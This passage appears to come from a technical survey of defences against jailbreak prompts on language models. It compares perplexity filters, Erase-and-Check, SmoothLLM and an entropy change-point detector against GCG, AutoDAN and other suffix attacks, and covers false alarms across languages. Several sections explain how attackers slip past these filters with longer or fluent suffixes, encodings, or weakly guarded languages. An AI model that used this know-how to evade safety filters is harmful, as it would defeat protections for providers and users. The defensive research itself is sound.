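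With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, the suffix length that Jain and colleagues tested. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 lets through at most $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ of them, or one in $10^{30}$. In effect, the filter cuts the attacker's options from 32,000 per token to an average of at most 1,000. Pratap and colleagues cite measurements by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000.

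The bound shows that the filter makes the search space much smaller, but it doesn't rule out working attacks in what remains. The filter might remove every working suffix or leave $10^{40}$ of them. A search with the 513,000 model evaluations used in the original GCG work samples a negligible part of the space with or without the filter, so its success depends on how common working suffixes are in the regions it explores. The attacker can also use a longer suffix. At 30 tokens, the same threshold allows up to $10^{90}$ strings again. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) similarly caution that the count of misjudged strings in their proof about output filters puts no lower limit on the average error.

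The bound also assumes that the filter scores the suffix separately from the request. A filter with 10-token windows that line up with the suffix does this, and leaves at most $10^{30}$ options for each half of the suffix. A whole-prompt filter scores the request and suffix together. With the 60-token request from the dilution example and a whole-prompt threshold of 1,000, the 20 suffix tokens can average 17.1 nats each. The bound is then about $10^{149}$, which is more than the number of possible 20-token suffixes, so it doesn't rule any of them out.

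### Is detection easier than robustness?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, for images, detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly. He defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. The detector is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$, either rejects it or still gives the right label. Given a detector that is robust up to $\epsilon$, one can build an ordinary classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$ with no higher error rate, even though the classifier's task looks much harder because it cannot reject anything.

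The classifier runs the detector on the altered image $\hat{x}$ and, if the detector accepts it, uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. Suppose the attacker moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search always finds an image, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. That image is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ away from $x$, and the detector never gives a wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

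A similar construction turns a robust classifier into a detector that covers twice the distance. Both constructions require a search far too slow to run, so the equivalence ignores computing time. However, neither needs extra training data, and Tramèr considers the need for data a likelier obstacle to robust classifiers than computing time.

The theorem is useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. The results published for 12 of 14 image detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. One detector's figures implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best existing classifier had 30%. Tramèr attributes these results mainly to testing against fixed attacks.

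The proof does not carry over well to suffixes. It requires a limit on how far the attacker can move the input, but Jain and colleagues, who cite the result, point out that the only such limit for attackers on language models is the context length. The proof also requires a true distance, and Tramèr notes that the size of an adversarial patch on an image is not one, because it violates the triangle inequality. The length of an appended suffix is not one either, because appending can turn a prompt into a longer one but cannot turn it back. Counting token insertions, deletions and replacements would give a true distance, but "how to make a bomb" is only one replacement away from "how to make a cake", so a detector robust to any 20 edits would have to reject ordinary requests.

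Suffix detection is also easier in one respect, because an image classifier has to recover the right label, while a chat service can refuse any prompt with a gibberish suffix, even if the request itself is harmless. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that suffix detection is hard, though its lesson about fixed attacks applies equally to text.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

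This rules out a filter that uses little compute and works for every possible model, but such a filter could still work for the models people actually use. The paper acknowledges that the model in its proof may be contrived. It concludes that safety has to come from inside the model, which favours refusal training over filters, but the theorem does not show that such training succeeds.

### Erase-and-Check

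*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents Erase-and-Check, a method that does not depend on what a suffix looks like. It uses a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as harmful or harmless based on its meaning. Erase-and-Check removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to the last $d$. It runs the guard model on the full prompt and every shortened version, and flags the prompt if the guard model flags any of them.

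For harmful requests $P$ from any distribution and any suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[\text{Erase-and-Check flags } P+\alpha] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{the guard flags } P]$$

The proof is that removing exactly $|\alpha|$ tokens leaves $P$, so the guard always checks the request without the suffix. For example, with a 16-token request, a 20-token suffix and $d = 20$, the last shortened version is the request itself.

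The guarantee covers both gibberish and fluent suffixes, and it holds even if the attacker has the guard model's weights. This matters because guard models are themselves vulnerable. When Kumar and colleagues ran GCG against their guard model without erasing, 12 adversarial tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

The method guarantees a detection rate only as high as the guard's rate on plain requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as the guard, flagged 92% of the 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier, flagged all 120 that it had not seen in training, but its training data included the other 400, so it may not do as well on other kinds of harmful request.

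The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt of $n$ tokens:

| Position of the adversarial tokens | Growth in guard calls | Calls for $n = 36$, $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d + 1$ | 21 |
| One block anywhere | $O(nd)$ | 531 |
| Scattered | $O(n^d)$ | about 55 billion |

For scattered tokens, Kumar and colleagues reached $d = 6$ with DistilBERT, at 28 seconds per prompt. For suffixes, checking a random 30% of the shortened versions still caught over 90% of GCG attacks, but the guarantee requires checking every version.

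Each additional check can also raise a false alarm. Erasing the last two words of "How do I kill a Python process" leaves "How do I kill a", which a guard might flag. With $d = 20$, the method correctly passed 97% of safe prompts written by ChatGPT when it used Llama 2, and 98% when it used DistilBERT. These prompts averaged about 15 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how the method handles long documents.

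An attacker can defeat a fixed $d$ with a suffix of $d+1$ tokens. The operator could instead erase back to the start of the prompt, which covers suffixes of any length and takes about $n$ guard calls, but false alarms tend to rise with the number of erased tokens. Erasing tokens doesn't cover attacks that reword the request itself, because then no shortened version equals a plain harmful request. Kumar and colleagues leave that case open, and it includes semantic jailbreaks.

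### SmoothLLM

Erase-and-Check flags a prompt if any version of it looks harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that if it required a majority, the guarantee would cover suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses a majority vote over the model's answers. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each. The protected model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are harmful, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

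Their guarantee assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the probability that a single altered copy does not produce a harmful answer. The probability that the defence succeeds is then

$$\mathrm{DSP} = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Under the assumption, $\alpha$ is the chance that at least $k$ changes land in the suffix. If the prompt has $m$ characters, the suffix has $m_S$ and the defence picks $M$ characters to replace, the chance that exactly $i$ of them are in the suffix is

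$$\Pr[i] = \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M}$$

The original paper has $M$ instead of $m_S$ in the first binomial. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) corrects this error. The full formula also accounts for replacements that happen to pick the same character again.

The average Llama 2 attack prompt in the SmoothLLM tests had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At $q = 10\%$ the defence replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes to the suffix are enough to break the attack, the chance $\alpha$ that a single copy breaks it is about 78%, and a vote over ten copies raises the defence's success rate to 99%. If it takes twelve changes, $\alpha$ drops to about 9% and the defence succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so the guarantee depends heavily on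 $k$, the number of changes needed to break the attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and support it with measurements on GCG suffixes, in which some ways of changing 10% of the characters cut the success rate to below 1%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found no sharp cut-off at any $k$. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell exponentially as more characters changed, and their fitted curves level off at 1.3% for scattered changes and 4.3% for changes to a contiguous patch.

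Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose a weaker assumption, that an attack with $k$ or more changed characters still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies the lower bound on $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $k = 8$, the 99% in the example becomes about 98%. The correction is small, but the operator has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks. Their estimates come from two 7-billion-parameter models, and they note that PAIR, which writes readable prompts, would need a higher $k$ than GCG. A new search method that favoured suffixes that survive character changes could make the estimate worthless.

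The proof also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. Even when its assumptions hold, the protected model has to answer $N$ times, usually up to 20. Robey and colleagues compare this favourably with the roughly 256,000 queries GCG needs for one suffix, but the operator has to run the extra queries for every prompt, including harmless ones. The random changes also make ordinary answers worse. With $q = 5\%$ and $N = 20$, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

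### Why CUSUM's optimality doesn't carry over

The entropy change-point detector takes its accumulation rule from CUSUM. In the classical setting, observations are independent and follow a known distribution $f_0$ before the change and another, $f_1$, after it. CUSUM adds up the log-likelihood ratios $\log\,(f_1(x)/f_0(x))$, which measure how much better $f_1$ fits each observation. Among rules with the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay before the alarm. Gary Lorden proved this asymptotically in 1971, and George Moustakides proved it exactly in 1986.

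A log-likelihood ratio has a negative average before the change and a positive one after it. Pratap and colleagues say the guarantee depends on this condition. The negative average makes the running total $W$ keep falling back to zero on ordinary text. Standardised entropy has no built-in negative average, so the detector needs a positive slack $k$ to keep $W$ from growing large on long harmless messages.

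A textbook case shows what the slack would have to be. Suppose the standardised entropies $Z$ were independent and normal with variance 1, and a suffix raised their mean from 0 to $\delta$. The log-likelihood ratio would be

$$\log\frac{f_1(Z)}{f_0(Z)} = \delta\left(Z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

so the optimal slack would be $\delta/2$, or 0.75 for a rise of 1.5. The main setting of Alshaalan and Rodrigues, $k = 0$, isn't optimal for any positive rise, even under these ideal conditions.

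Real entropies aren't independent, and a difficult passage can produce a run of high values, so false-alarm rates calculated under independence don't apply. An attacker who knows the detector can also choose suffixes with a different entropy pattern, so $f_1$ is not a fixed distribution that the defender can know.

Surprisal comes closer to what the theory requires. In the token-labelling method of Hu and colleagues, $s_t - \log|\Sigma|$ is a true log-likelihood ratio, but only if the attacker picks tokens uniformly, as they assume. Alshaalan and Rodrigues call their use of CUSUM a heuristic and do not claim it is optimal, so the evidence for their detector is experimental.

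## Tests against fixed sets of attacks

In 2023, perplexity filters caught nearly every GCG prompt in researchers' tests. By 2026, on a test set of mostly fluent suffixes, whole-prompt perplexity did no better than guessing, and a newer detector reached an F1 between 0.77 and 0.85. None of the searches that produced the attacks in these tests used the scores of the filter being tested.

### GCG suffixes

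Jain and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps to find 20-token suffixes that worked on both Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. They then tested their two perplexity filters on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters. On ChatGLM-6B, 1% of attack prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, and the share rounded to zero on the other four models. With the windowed filter, it rounded to zero on all five.

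This test had little chance of showing a difference between the two filters. AdvBench requests are single short sentences, so a 20-token suffix makes up about half of the prompt or more, and the request does little to dilute the suffix's score. The suffixes succeeded 96% of the time on Guanaco and 79% on Vicuna, but only 12% on MPT-7B-Chat and 4% on ChatGLM, so on the last two models the filter was mostly catching prompts that would have failed anyway.

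The token-labelling method of Hu and colleagues did equally well. They tested it on 107 GCG prompts and 107 plain requests, and it classified every prompt correctly with each of eight scoring models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The labels of individual tokens were slightly less accurate. With GPT-2 and the default settings, the method found 98% of the suffix tokens, but about 11% of the tokens it labelled adversarial belonged to the request, giving a token-level F1 of 0.94. Tuning the settings raised F1 to 0.98 with the same GPT-2 and above 0.99 with Llama 2. Hu and colleagues don't describe a separate test set for the tuning, so these two figures may be a little high.

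The method assumes that attackers pick tokens almost at random, as GCG nearly does. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), GCG suffixes had a median perplexity of about 29,900, or 10.3 nats per token, when scored with Qwen models. Hu and colleagues' default cut-off is about 9.8 nats. The comparison is rough because the scoring models differ, but it suggests why a detector with such a high cut-off missed no attacks.

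In both studies, the prompts without a suffix were plain harmful requests. These are short, grammatical English sentences, so they contrast with GCG's output about as strongly as possible. Alon and Kamfonas ran a harder test with about 175,000 regular prompts, including programming tasks, reading-comprehension questions and people's conversations with GPT-4. They generated 1,407 attack prompts by running GCG against Vicuna-7B on 67 AdvBench requests, which took 50 hours on one A100 GPU.

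Their classifier, which uses perplexity and length, caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test portion. They excluded ten more prompts that still contained the filler exclamation marks. The classifier's overall $F_2$ was 94.2%. A plain perplexity threshold of 1,000, almost exactly the best single value, scored 87.2%, and a threshold of 400 scored 83.3%. Nearly all the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 400, so the lower threshold must have lost points by flagging more of the regular prompts. Adding length let the classifier catch the less extreme attacks without flagging those extra regular prompts.

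### Semantic jailbreaks

The same test portion contained 23 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4, and the classifier caught none of them. These misses lowered its $F_2$ only from 99.1% to 94.2% because the human-written jailbreaks were just 6% of the attacks. If half of the attacks had been human-written, the classifier would have scored about 55%, even with no false alarms.

Pratap and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, but these all came from the same 100 prompts, so the effective sample is smaller than 3,000. The result also follows partly from their definition, since they count a prompt as semantic only if its perplexity is in the ordinary range. Still, they had little trouble finding public jailbreaks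 that fit the definition, and the result agrees with the 23 misses in 2023.

### Ciphers and encodings

The characters-per-token filter has the highest scores on a large test set. Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways: Base64, binary, reversed text, leetspeak and a Caesar cipher. With one threshold per tokeniser, the filter separated encoded from plain prompts with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy. Reversed text was the hardest to detect. The filter needed about three tokens to recognise an encoding.

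About 84% of the prompts were encoded, so labelling every prompt "encoded" would have been right that often. The F1 scores, between 0.991 and 0.998, show that the method does separate encoded prompts from the rest. Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts they tested, but with one number to fit and about 120,000 prompts, this can't have inflated the result much.

They also computed perplexity with three small models and found that it did not clearly separate encoded prompts from plain ones. For ciphers, then, the statistic that takes less compute works better. The test contained no adversarial suffixes, and most of the encoded prompts were harmless. It therefore measures how well the filter recognises an encoding, and its accuracy isn't comparable with detection rates for GCG.

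### Fluent suffixes and perplexity-matched prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a much harder test for suffix detectors. They appended suffixes from five attack families to harmful requests, 1,012 prompts in all:

| Family | Prompts | How it produces a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 200 | Swaps tokens, guided by gradients |
| AutoDAN | 200 | Adds one token at a time, rewarding both compliance and readability |
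| AdvPrompter | 312 | Trains a small language model to write suffixes |
| BEAST | 100 | Extends several candidate suffixes at once and keeps the most promising |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 200 | Recombines successful prompts with a genetic algorithm |

Despite their similar names, AutoDAN-HGA and AutoDAN come from different research groups. The search for some of the GCG suffixes also rewarded getting past Llama Guard, Meta's guard model.

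Half of the 1,012 benign prompts came from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues sorted the perplexities of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts into 70 bins, then picked benign prompts so that their perplexities had a matching distribution. They did this separately for each of six chat models. They chose thresholds by five-fold cross-validation, tuning each detector for the best F1 on four parts of the prompts and testing it on the fifth.

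| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed perplexity, F1 / AUROC | Entropy change-point, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

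Whole-prompt perplexity performs at chance because the matching removed the difference it relies on. Its F1 was 0.67 on every model, the same as flagging every prompt when half of them are attacks (precision is 50%, recall is 100%, and $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5 = 0.67$). This is the baseline for the other F1 scores. On Llama-2-7B, the best windowed filter exceeds it by 0.07 and the change-point detector by 0.15.

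Windowed perplexity still works to some extent, but the best window length was one token on two models, ten on three and fifteen on one. An operator would therefore have to tune the length for each model.

The change-point detector outperforms the windowed filter most clearly on the two Llama models. On the other four models, its average F1 lead was smaller than the variation in its F1 across the five test parts. On Vicuna-7B, the two detectors tied on F1, and the windowed filter had the higher AUROC.

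Part of the lead may also come from length, which tends to raise the running total. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the benign prompts for perplexity but not for length, and every attack has an extra suffix. Their results with different slack values are consistent with this. A slack of −0.5, which makes length count for more, gave the best F1 on all six models, from 0.81 to 0.86. Reducing the effect of length with a slack of 0.5 lowered the F1 on both Vicuna models to about 0.70, below the windowed filter. A test on prompts of equal length would show how much of the lead is due to the suffix itself.

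### Accumulation compared with entropy

The change-point detector differs from a windowed filter in two ways: it measures entropy instead of surprisal, and it accumulates values instead of averaging them over a window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues separated the two on Llama-2-7B by testing all four combinations, with zero slack and one-token windows:

| Method | Surprisal, F1 / AUROC | Entropy, F1 / AUROC |
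|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Window | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

Accumulation raises F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Entropy does worse than surprisal with either method. As Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge, the improvement comes mainly from accumulating evidence, not from using entropy.

Adding up the scores helps detect fluent text. Suppose a 20-token GCG suffix stays 3 units above the baseline and a 60-token fluent suffix stays only 1 unit above it. With zero slack, both add 60 to the running total. A window average would be 3 for the GCG suffix and 1 for the fluent one, and many ordinary sentences contain a stretch that averages 1. Making each token more probable therefore helps an attacker less against a running total if the suffix has to be longer. The averaged traces on the conference poster show this pattern, rising abruptly for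 GCG and gradually for the fluent families.

The ablation covers only one model, but it suggests that an operator who already computes surprisals could improve a windowed filter considerably by changing the final step, without computing entropies.

### Attack families left out of the tuning

In the main test, all five attack families appear in both the tuning data and the test data. To simulate a new attack method, which would not have been available for tuning, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one family at a time, chose the threshold using the other four, and tested on the missing family together with the benign prompts.

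At the standard slack of zero, the change-point detector lost its advantage. Its mean F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, depending on the number of families in the pool, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. With the slack at −0.5, it led again by 0.02 or 0.03. The comparison slightly favours the windowed filter, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues report whichever window length scored best on each missing family.

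Most of the drop in F1 from about 0.8 to below 0.5 could come from the ratio of attacks to benign prompts. A single family has 100 to 312 attacks, while the benign set has 1,012 prompts. With that benign set, a detector that catches 85% of attacks and flags 30% of benign prompts would have an F1 of 0.79 on 1,012 attacks but 0.50 on 200. AUROC doesn't depend on this ratio. With the slack at −0.5, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 for both detectors, so their scores still rank unfamiliar attacks above most benign prompts. The test does cast doubt on the claim that entropy accumulation, at its standard setting, beats a windowed filter on attacks not used in tuning.

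### Where the alarm goes off

An operator may want to know which part of a prompt is suspicious, for example to remove it and answer the rest. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recorded where each detector raised its alarm on Llama-2-7B. Of the prompts that triggered the change-point detector, 79.6% were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, and the rest were benign. For windowed perplexity, the share with alarms only inside the suffix was 17.0% to 46.3%, depending on the window length.

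This comparison exaggerates the gap. Alshaalan and Rodrigues put an alarm in a separate category when its window starts in the request and ends in the suffix, even though the filter has found the attack and is off by a few tokens at most. Counting these alarms as correct raises the share for 15-token windows from 38.7% to 66.3%. Most of the remaining difference comes from alarms on benign prompts.

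CUSUM's design also makes late alarms more likely, because the total has to build up before it crosses the threshold, and the suffix always comes last in these prompts. An operator who wanted to cut out the suffix would need the detector's estimate of where it starts, and the alarm's location is weak evidence of how accurate that estimate is.

### Why scores fell after 2023

Attackers have learned to write fluent suffixes that perplexity filters can miss. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) gives perplexities for GCG and AutoDAN attacks on Llama 2. Plain AdvBench requests ranged from about 6 to 320, and AutoDAN prompts from 12 to 270, while most GCG prompts were above 6,000. The method of Jain and colleagues would set the threshold at 320, which catches most of the GCG prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts. *Logit-Gap Steering* reports that a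 perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but cut the rate for a set of newer suffixes, with a median perplexity of 23, only from 76.9% to 76.0%.

The choice of benign prompts also lowered the scores. To isolate this effect, Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept the attacks fixed, replaced the benign prompts with ones whose perplexities were two or three times those of the fluent attacks, and retuned the thresholds each time. At the highest setting, the mean F1 of the best windowed filter fell from 0.77 to 0.74, while that of the change-point detector stayed at about 0.82. On a separate, smaller set for Llama-2-7B, the AUROC of a filter with 15-token windows fell from 0.81 to 0.67.

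A filter's score on a fixed set therefore depends heavily on how the researchers assembled that set. The change-point detector scored an F1 of 0.82 on an earlier collection of prompts and 0.98 on the attack data released with SPD, a trained detector by Candogan and colleagues (2025). The near-perfect results of 2023 and the chance-level results of 2026 both come from deliberately chosen prompts. Neither predicts how well whole-prompt perplexity would work on a service's own mix of plain questions, code and foreign-language text.

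Fluent suffixes are less of a problem for guard models, because the harmful request still precedes the suffix. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Llama Guard flagged 95% of the AdvPrompter prompts aimed at Llama-2-7B before the model answered. It flagged 65% of the prompts from the genetic version of AutoDAN. The change-point study used different prompts, so these rates can't be used to rank the two approaches directly.

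The comparison in the change-point study also favours its entropy detector over windowed perplexity, because several of the attack searches rewarded low perplexity, which works against perplexity filters in general, while none aimed for low entropy. Accumulated surprisal has passed a slightly harder test, since it scored highest on attacks that were already optimised for low surprisal. But those searches minimised the average surprisal over the suffix, and none penalised the running total that the detector measures.

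## False alarms on benign prompts

Most prompts that reach a filter are harmless, but some are hard for a language model to predict. Reported false-positive rates range from about one prompt in 26,000 to nearly every prompt, depending mainly on which benign prompts the researchers used and how they set the threshold. Because attacks are rare, even a rate of 0.1% can mean that most alarms are false.

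### Which harmless prompts look improbable

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of roughly 175,000 regular prompts from seven datasets. Prompts in proper English mostly had low perplexity, but some regular prompts, mainly short messages with code, mathematics, misspellings or non-English words, had perplexity ten times as high as the GCG attacks.

Short messages get high perplexity scores because the filter scores them without the surrounding conversation. "B" is a natural reply to a multiple-choice question but hard to predict on its own. Alon and Kamfonas got no perplexity value for 33 one-word messages, including "Continue", "433" and "conservative", because the usual calculation skips the first token, which left nothing to average. An operator can let such messages through at little risk, since one word is too short to contain an adversarial suffix. Scoring a message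 together with the earlier turns would help with slightly longer replies.

Code and mathematics mix very predictable tokens with arbitrary ones. A model can predict the bracket that closes a function call, but not a variable name, a constant or the random part of a web address. The predictable tokens often offset the arbitrary ones over a whole prompt, but a 10-token window may contain mostly arbitrary ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely sources of false alarms, and warns that one threshold and window length may not suit every topic.

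Misspellings score high because the tokeniser splits them into fragments that rarely follow one another. In a language that is rare in the scoring model's training data, this can happen to most words.

### How often filters flag ordinary prompts

Jain and colleagues ran their two filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for comparing chat models. Each model scored the prompts for its own filter:

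| Model | Flagged by plain filter | Flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

The instructions are the same in every row, but the rates differ by up to a factor of six. Their threshold contributes to this because it depends only on the highest-scoring AdvBench request, and the procedure doesn't limit how many benign prompts exceed it. Setting the threshold from benign text avoids this problem. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a filter based on pairs of tokens, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of natural text pass. The operator then knows the false-positive rate in advance, as long as real traffic resembles that text, but has to accept the resulting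 detection rate.

Alon and Kamfonas warn that plain perplexity filtering risks many false positives. They don't report the rates, but their $F_2$ scores imply them. In terms of true positives (TP), false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP),

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

The perplexity-and-length classifier's score of 94.2%, with 355 true positives and 27 false negatives, allows only one false positive among about 26,000 regular test prompts, or 0.004%. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 1% for a plain perplexity threshold of 400, and between 0.1% and 0.3% for a threshold of 1,000. All three rates are calculated from rounded scores.

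These rates are far below those Jain and colleagues reported, but they come from favourable data. Two-thirds of the regular prompts belong to one dataset for training models to follow instructions, and only 4% are messages that people typed to a chat model. The test prompts also came from the same seven datasets as the training prompts, so false alarms are likely to be more common on a service with different traffic.

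Thresholds of 400 and 1,000 also transfer poorly to other tasks. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) applied them to prompts for image generators. At 400, the filter flagged safe prompts about as often as unsafe ones, or more often. At 1,000, it flagged fewer of both and missed over 80% of the unsafe ones.

Google's filter did much better on benign emails. With 20-token windows, it caught 81% of the injections from Beam Search, an attack that produces gibberish, without flagging any benign email. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 90.5%. The benign set may have been small, since one of the reported rates, 0.562%, would result from one false alarm in 178 emails. If there were 178 emails, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

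To catch fluent suffixes, a perplexity filter needs a threshold so low that it also flags ordinary text. *AutoDAN* (2023) reports a median perplexity of 126 for normal user prompts and 12 for its own suffixes. A filter would have to flag over 90% of normal prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

The entropy change-point detector of Alshaalan and Rodrigues was meant for such suffixes. In their main test on Llama-2-7B, benign prompts made up 20.45% of its alarms, so its precision was about 0.80. Combined with an F1 of 0.82, that gives a recall of about 84%. Since the test had equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 22%. The same calculation gives about 42% for a filter with 15-token windows.

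They do report rates for a smaller, separately built test, in which they raised the perplexity of the benign prompts in steps:

| Benign perplexity relative to fluent attacks | Change-point, false positives / true positives | 15-token windows, false positives / true positives |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 29% / 84% | 37% / 82% |
| Twice as high | 20% / 83% | 49% / 80% |
| Three times as high | 18% / 84% | 99% / 100% |

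The 99% partly reflects the choice of threshold, which maximised F1 on nearly equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts. Flagging everything in that mix already scores about 0.65, so a weak detector can get its best F1 by flagging almost every prompt. No service would use that threshold, or accept a false-alarm rate of 18%. With a stricter threshold, both detectors would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

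### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them attacks, and its filter catches 96% of the attacks. The number of real alarms is 96 whatever the false-positive rate, but the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on it:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.8% | 10 |
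| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.95% | 104 |
| 8.9% | about 89,000 | 0.11% | 927 |

The last row uses the average rate of Jain and colleagues' windowed filter. With a share $\pi$ of attacks, a true-positive rate $R$ and a false-positive rate $F$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Half of the alarms are real when $F$ is about $\pi R$, roughly 0.01% here. Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 96 would raise the precision in the middle row from 0.95% to only 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise it to 8.8%.

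Rates this low are also hard to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent benign prompts, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Establishing a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. The test portion in Alon and Kamfonas's study is close to that size, but the main change-point test used only 1,012 benign prompts.

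### Unequal burdens across languages

An average false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 5% of a service's benign prompts are in one language, and the filter flags 60% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is about 4%, which looks moderate, but the service is nearly unusable for speakers of that language.

There is little direct evidence on how large these differences are. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* that researchers design and test most jailbreak defences in English and other dominant languages. The main change-point test included benign questions in many languages, but the published rates are pooled across languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left Swahili and Finnish out of the smaller test to avoid extreme tokenisation effects, which makes the comparison between detectors cleaner but removes languages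 in which false alarms may be most common. They recommend that operators check false-positive rates separately by language and subject.

Unfamiliar languages may not always score higher. When GPT-2's tokeniser splits a character from a rare script, the first piece may be improbable, but the remaining pieces are often easy to predict, which lowers the average. The effect can therefore differ between unfamiliar languages written in Latin letters and those written in other scripts.

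*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tests a detector that compares a prompt's meaning with a stored list of English jailbreaks. On one benchmark, its AUROC was 0.993 in English but 0.847 to 0.884 after translation. A single threshold kept false positives within a strict limit in most language settings, but not all. This evidence is indirect, but if a detector based on meaning has this problem, a filter based on one model's token probabilities probably does too.

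An operator could set a threshold for each language, but an attacker could then write the request in the language with the loosest threshold. Refusal training also varies by language. Jiang and colleagues note that safety training covers less common languages less thoroughly, so for speakers of those languages, the filter may block too many benign prompts while the model refuses too few harmful requests.

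### What to do with a flagged prompt

Blocking a flagged prompt requires no further computation, but every false alarm leaves a user without an answer. At a false-alarm rate of 8.9%, someone who sends 20 benign prompts a day would have almost two blocked on average, and a programmer or a speaker of a rare language might have many more blocked. Jain and colleagues call dropping one in ten benign prompts "untenable". Models trained to refuse also turn down some benign prompts, but mostly ones that sound harmful.

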